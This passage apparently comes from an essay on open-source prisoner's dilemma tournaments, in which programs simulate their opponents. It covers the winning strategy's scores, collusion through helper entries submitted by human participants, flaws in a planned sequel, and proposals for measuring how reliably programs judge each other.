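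1. It simulated the opponent's current move, with tit-for-tat as the other player so that the simulations would end.
2. It simulated the next two moves, supposing that it defected twice in a row.
3. If the three answers were cooperate, defect, defect, it played tit-for-tat.
4. Otherwise it defected.

This is close to measuring p − q. CooperateBot cooperates all three times and DefectBot defects all three times, so the program defected against both. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then punishes defection, so the program cooperated with it.

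The winner scored 85.5 points. Plain tit-for-tat, which inspects nothing, came tenth with 66.2, and DefectBot came 26th with 57.0. Responding to past moves earned tit-for-tat 9.2 points more than DefectBot. The winner's 19-point lead over tit-for-tat is the best evidence from any of these tournaments that simulation can help, but this evidence is about repeated play, because the test checks for punishment in later games.

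Some of the winner's points came from collusion that Multicore hadn't arranged. A participant called roma submitted three programs that favoured Multicore's and then bet on it, reasoning that this was more likely to make a profit than trying to write a winner. Filan, whose program came third, realised only afterwards that entrants could use spare submissions this way. Multicore counted four such helpers for the winning program and two for the runner-up. Each helper added at most 2 points, and subtracting 2 for each still leaves the winner first with 77.5, followed by Filan, who had no helpers, with 76.7 and the runner-up with 76.0. Multicore also averaged 100 reruns and found that removing the helpers' points didn't change the order of the top five.

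King planned a sequel to correct these faults. The rules on its Manifold page ban secret agreements between players and set out three rounds, with all the code made public after each. Every simulation would run separately, with a time limit, so that it couldn't damage the tournament. But when Multicore tested the new software, it was at least a hundred times slower, and simulations of even simple programs regularly took more than 200 milliseconds. The new scoring also gave 3 points to the opponent of any program that failed to answer. This rewarded programs for making their opponents hang, which Mennen had tried to avoid doing in 2013.

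### What a fair measurement would need

A program's total score depends on how well it judges its opponents, how well they judge it, and how many opponents of each kind it meets. To measure how reliably a program judges others, an organiser would have to record each judgement and compare it with the right answer. For some programs, the right answers are known from theory. Duclaux and colleagues give the outcome of every pairing among twelve programs.

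For other opponents, the organiser could make two edited copies of each entry, one that always ends by cooperating and one that always ends by defecting, and run both against the opponent many times. The difference in how often the opponent cooperates estimates p − q, which shows whether the original entry should have cooperated. Programs such as CliqueBot would have to be handled separately, because any edit to the entry changes how they respond. The organiser could then report false positives and false negatives separately for each kind of opponent.

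Entering every program twice would show how much of a difference in scores is noise, as the identical CooperateBots did by accident in 2013. Participants also suggested having each program play against its own copy, which would have exposed the entry that defected against itself.

The organiser could find out what a method contributes by entering the same program with and without it. The 2014 tournament would have been more informative if CheeseBot had also played with its simulations switched off. One commenter in 2013 proposed letting programs run their opponents' code but not read it. Holding two contests with the same entrants, one under that rule and one with readable code, would separate what programs learn by running their opponents from what they learn by reading them.

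Nshepperd suggested publishing the tournament software in advance so that entrants could find errors in their code by testing it under contest conditions. The organiser should also record crashes and time-outs separately from defections, because a method that is too slow has failed in a different way from one that reaches the wrong conclusion.

The mix of programs entered matters most and is the hardest thing to control. An organiser can include standard programs in known proportions, recalculate the scores for other proportions, and keep old entries for new ones to play against. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes such a project. Robert Axelrod's tournaments, held around 1980, made tit-for-tat famous as a strategy for the repeated game. To find out how far his conclusions generalise, researchers rebuilt his second tournament and also ran a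 much larger one with every strategy available to them, from a modern library of more than 250.

That kind of check is possible only while the old programs still run. The 2013 entries and the code for the reruns are public, but they didn't work at first when Oesterheld tried them years later, and although he eventually got them running, he couldn't remember afterwards how he had done it.
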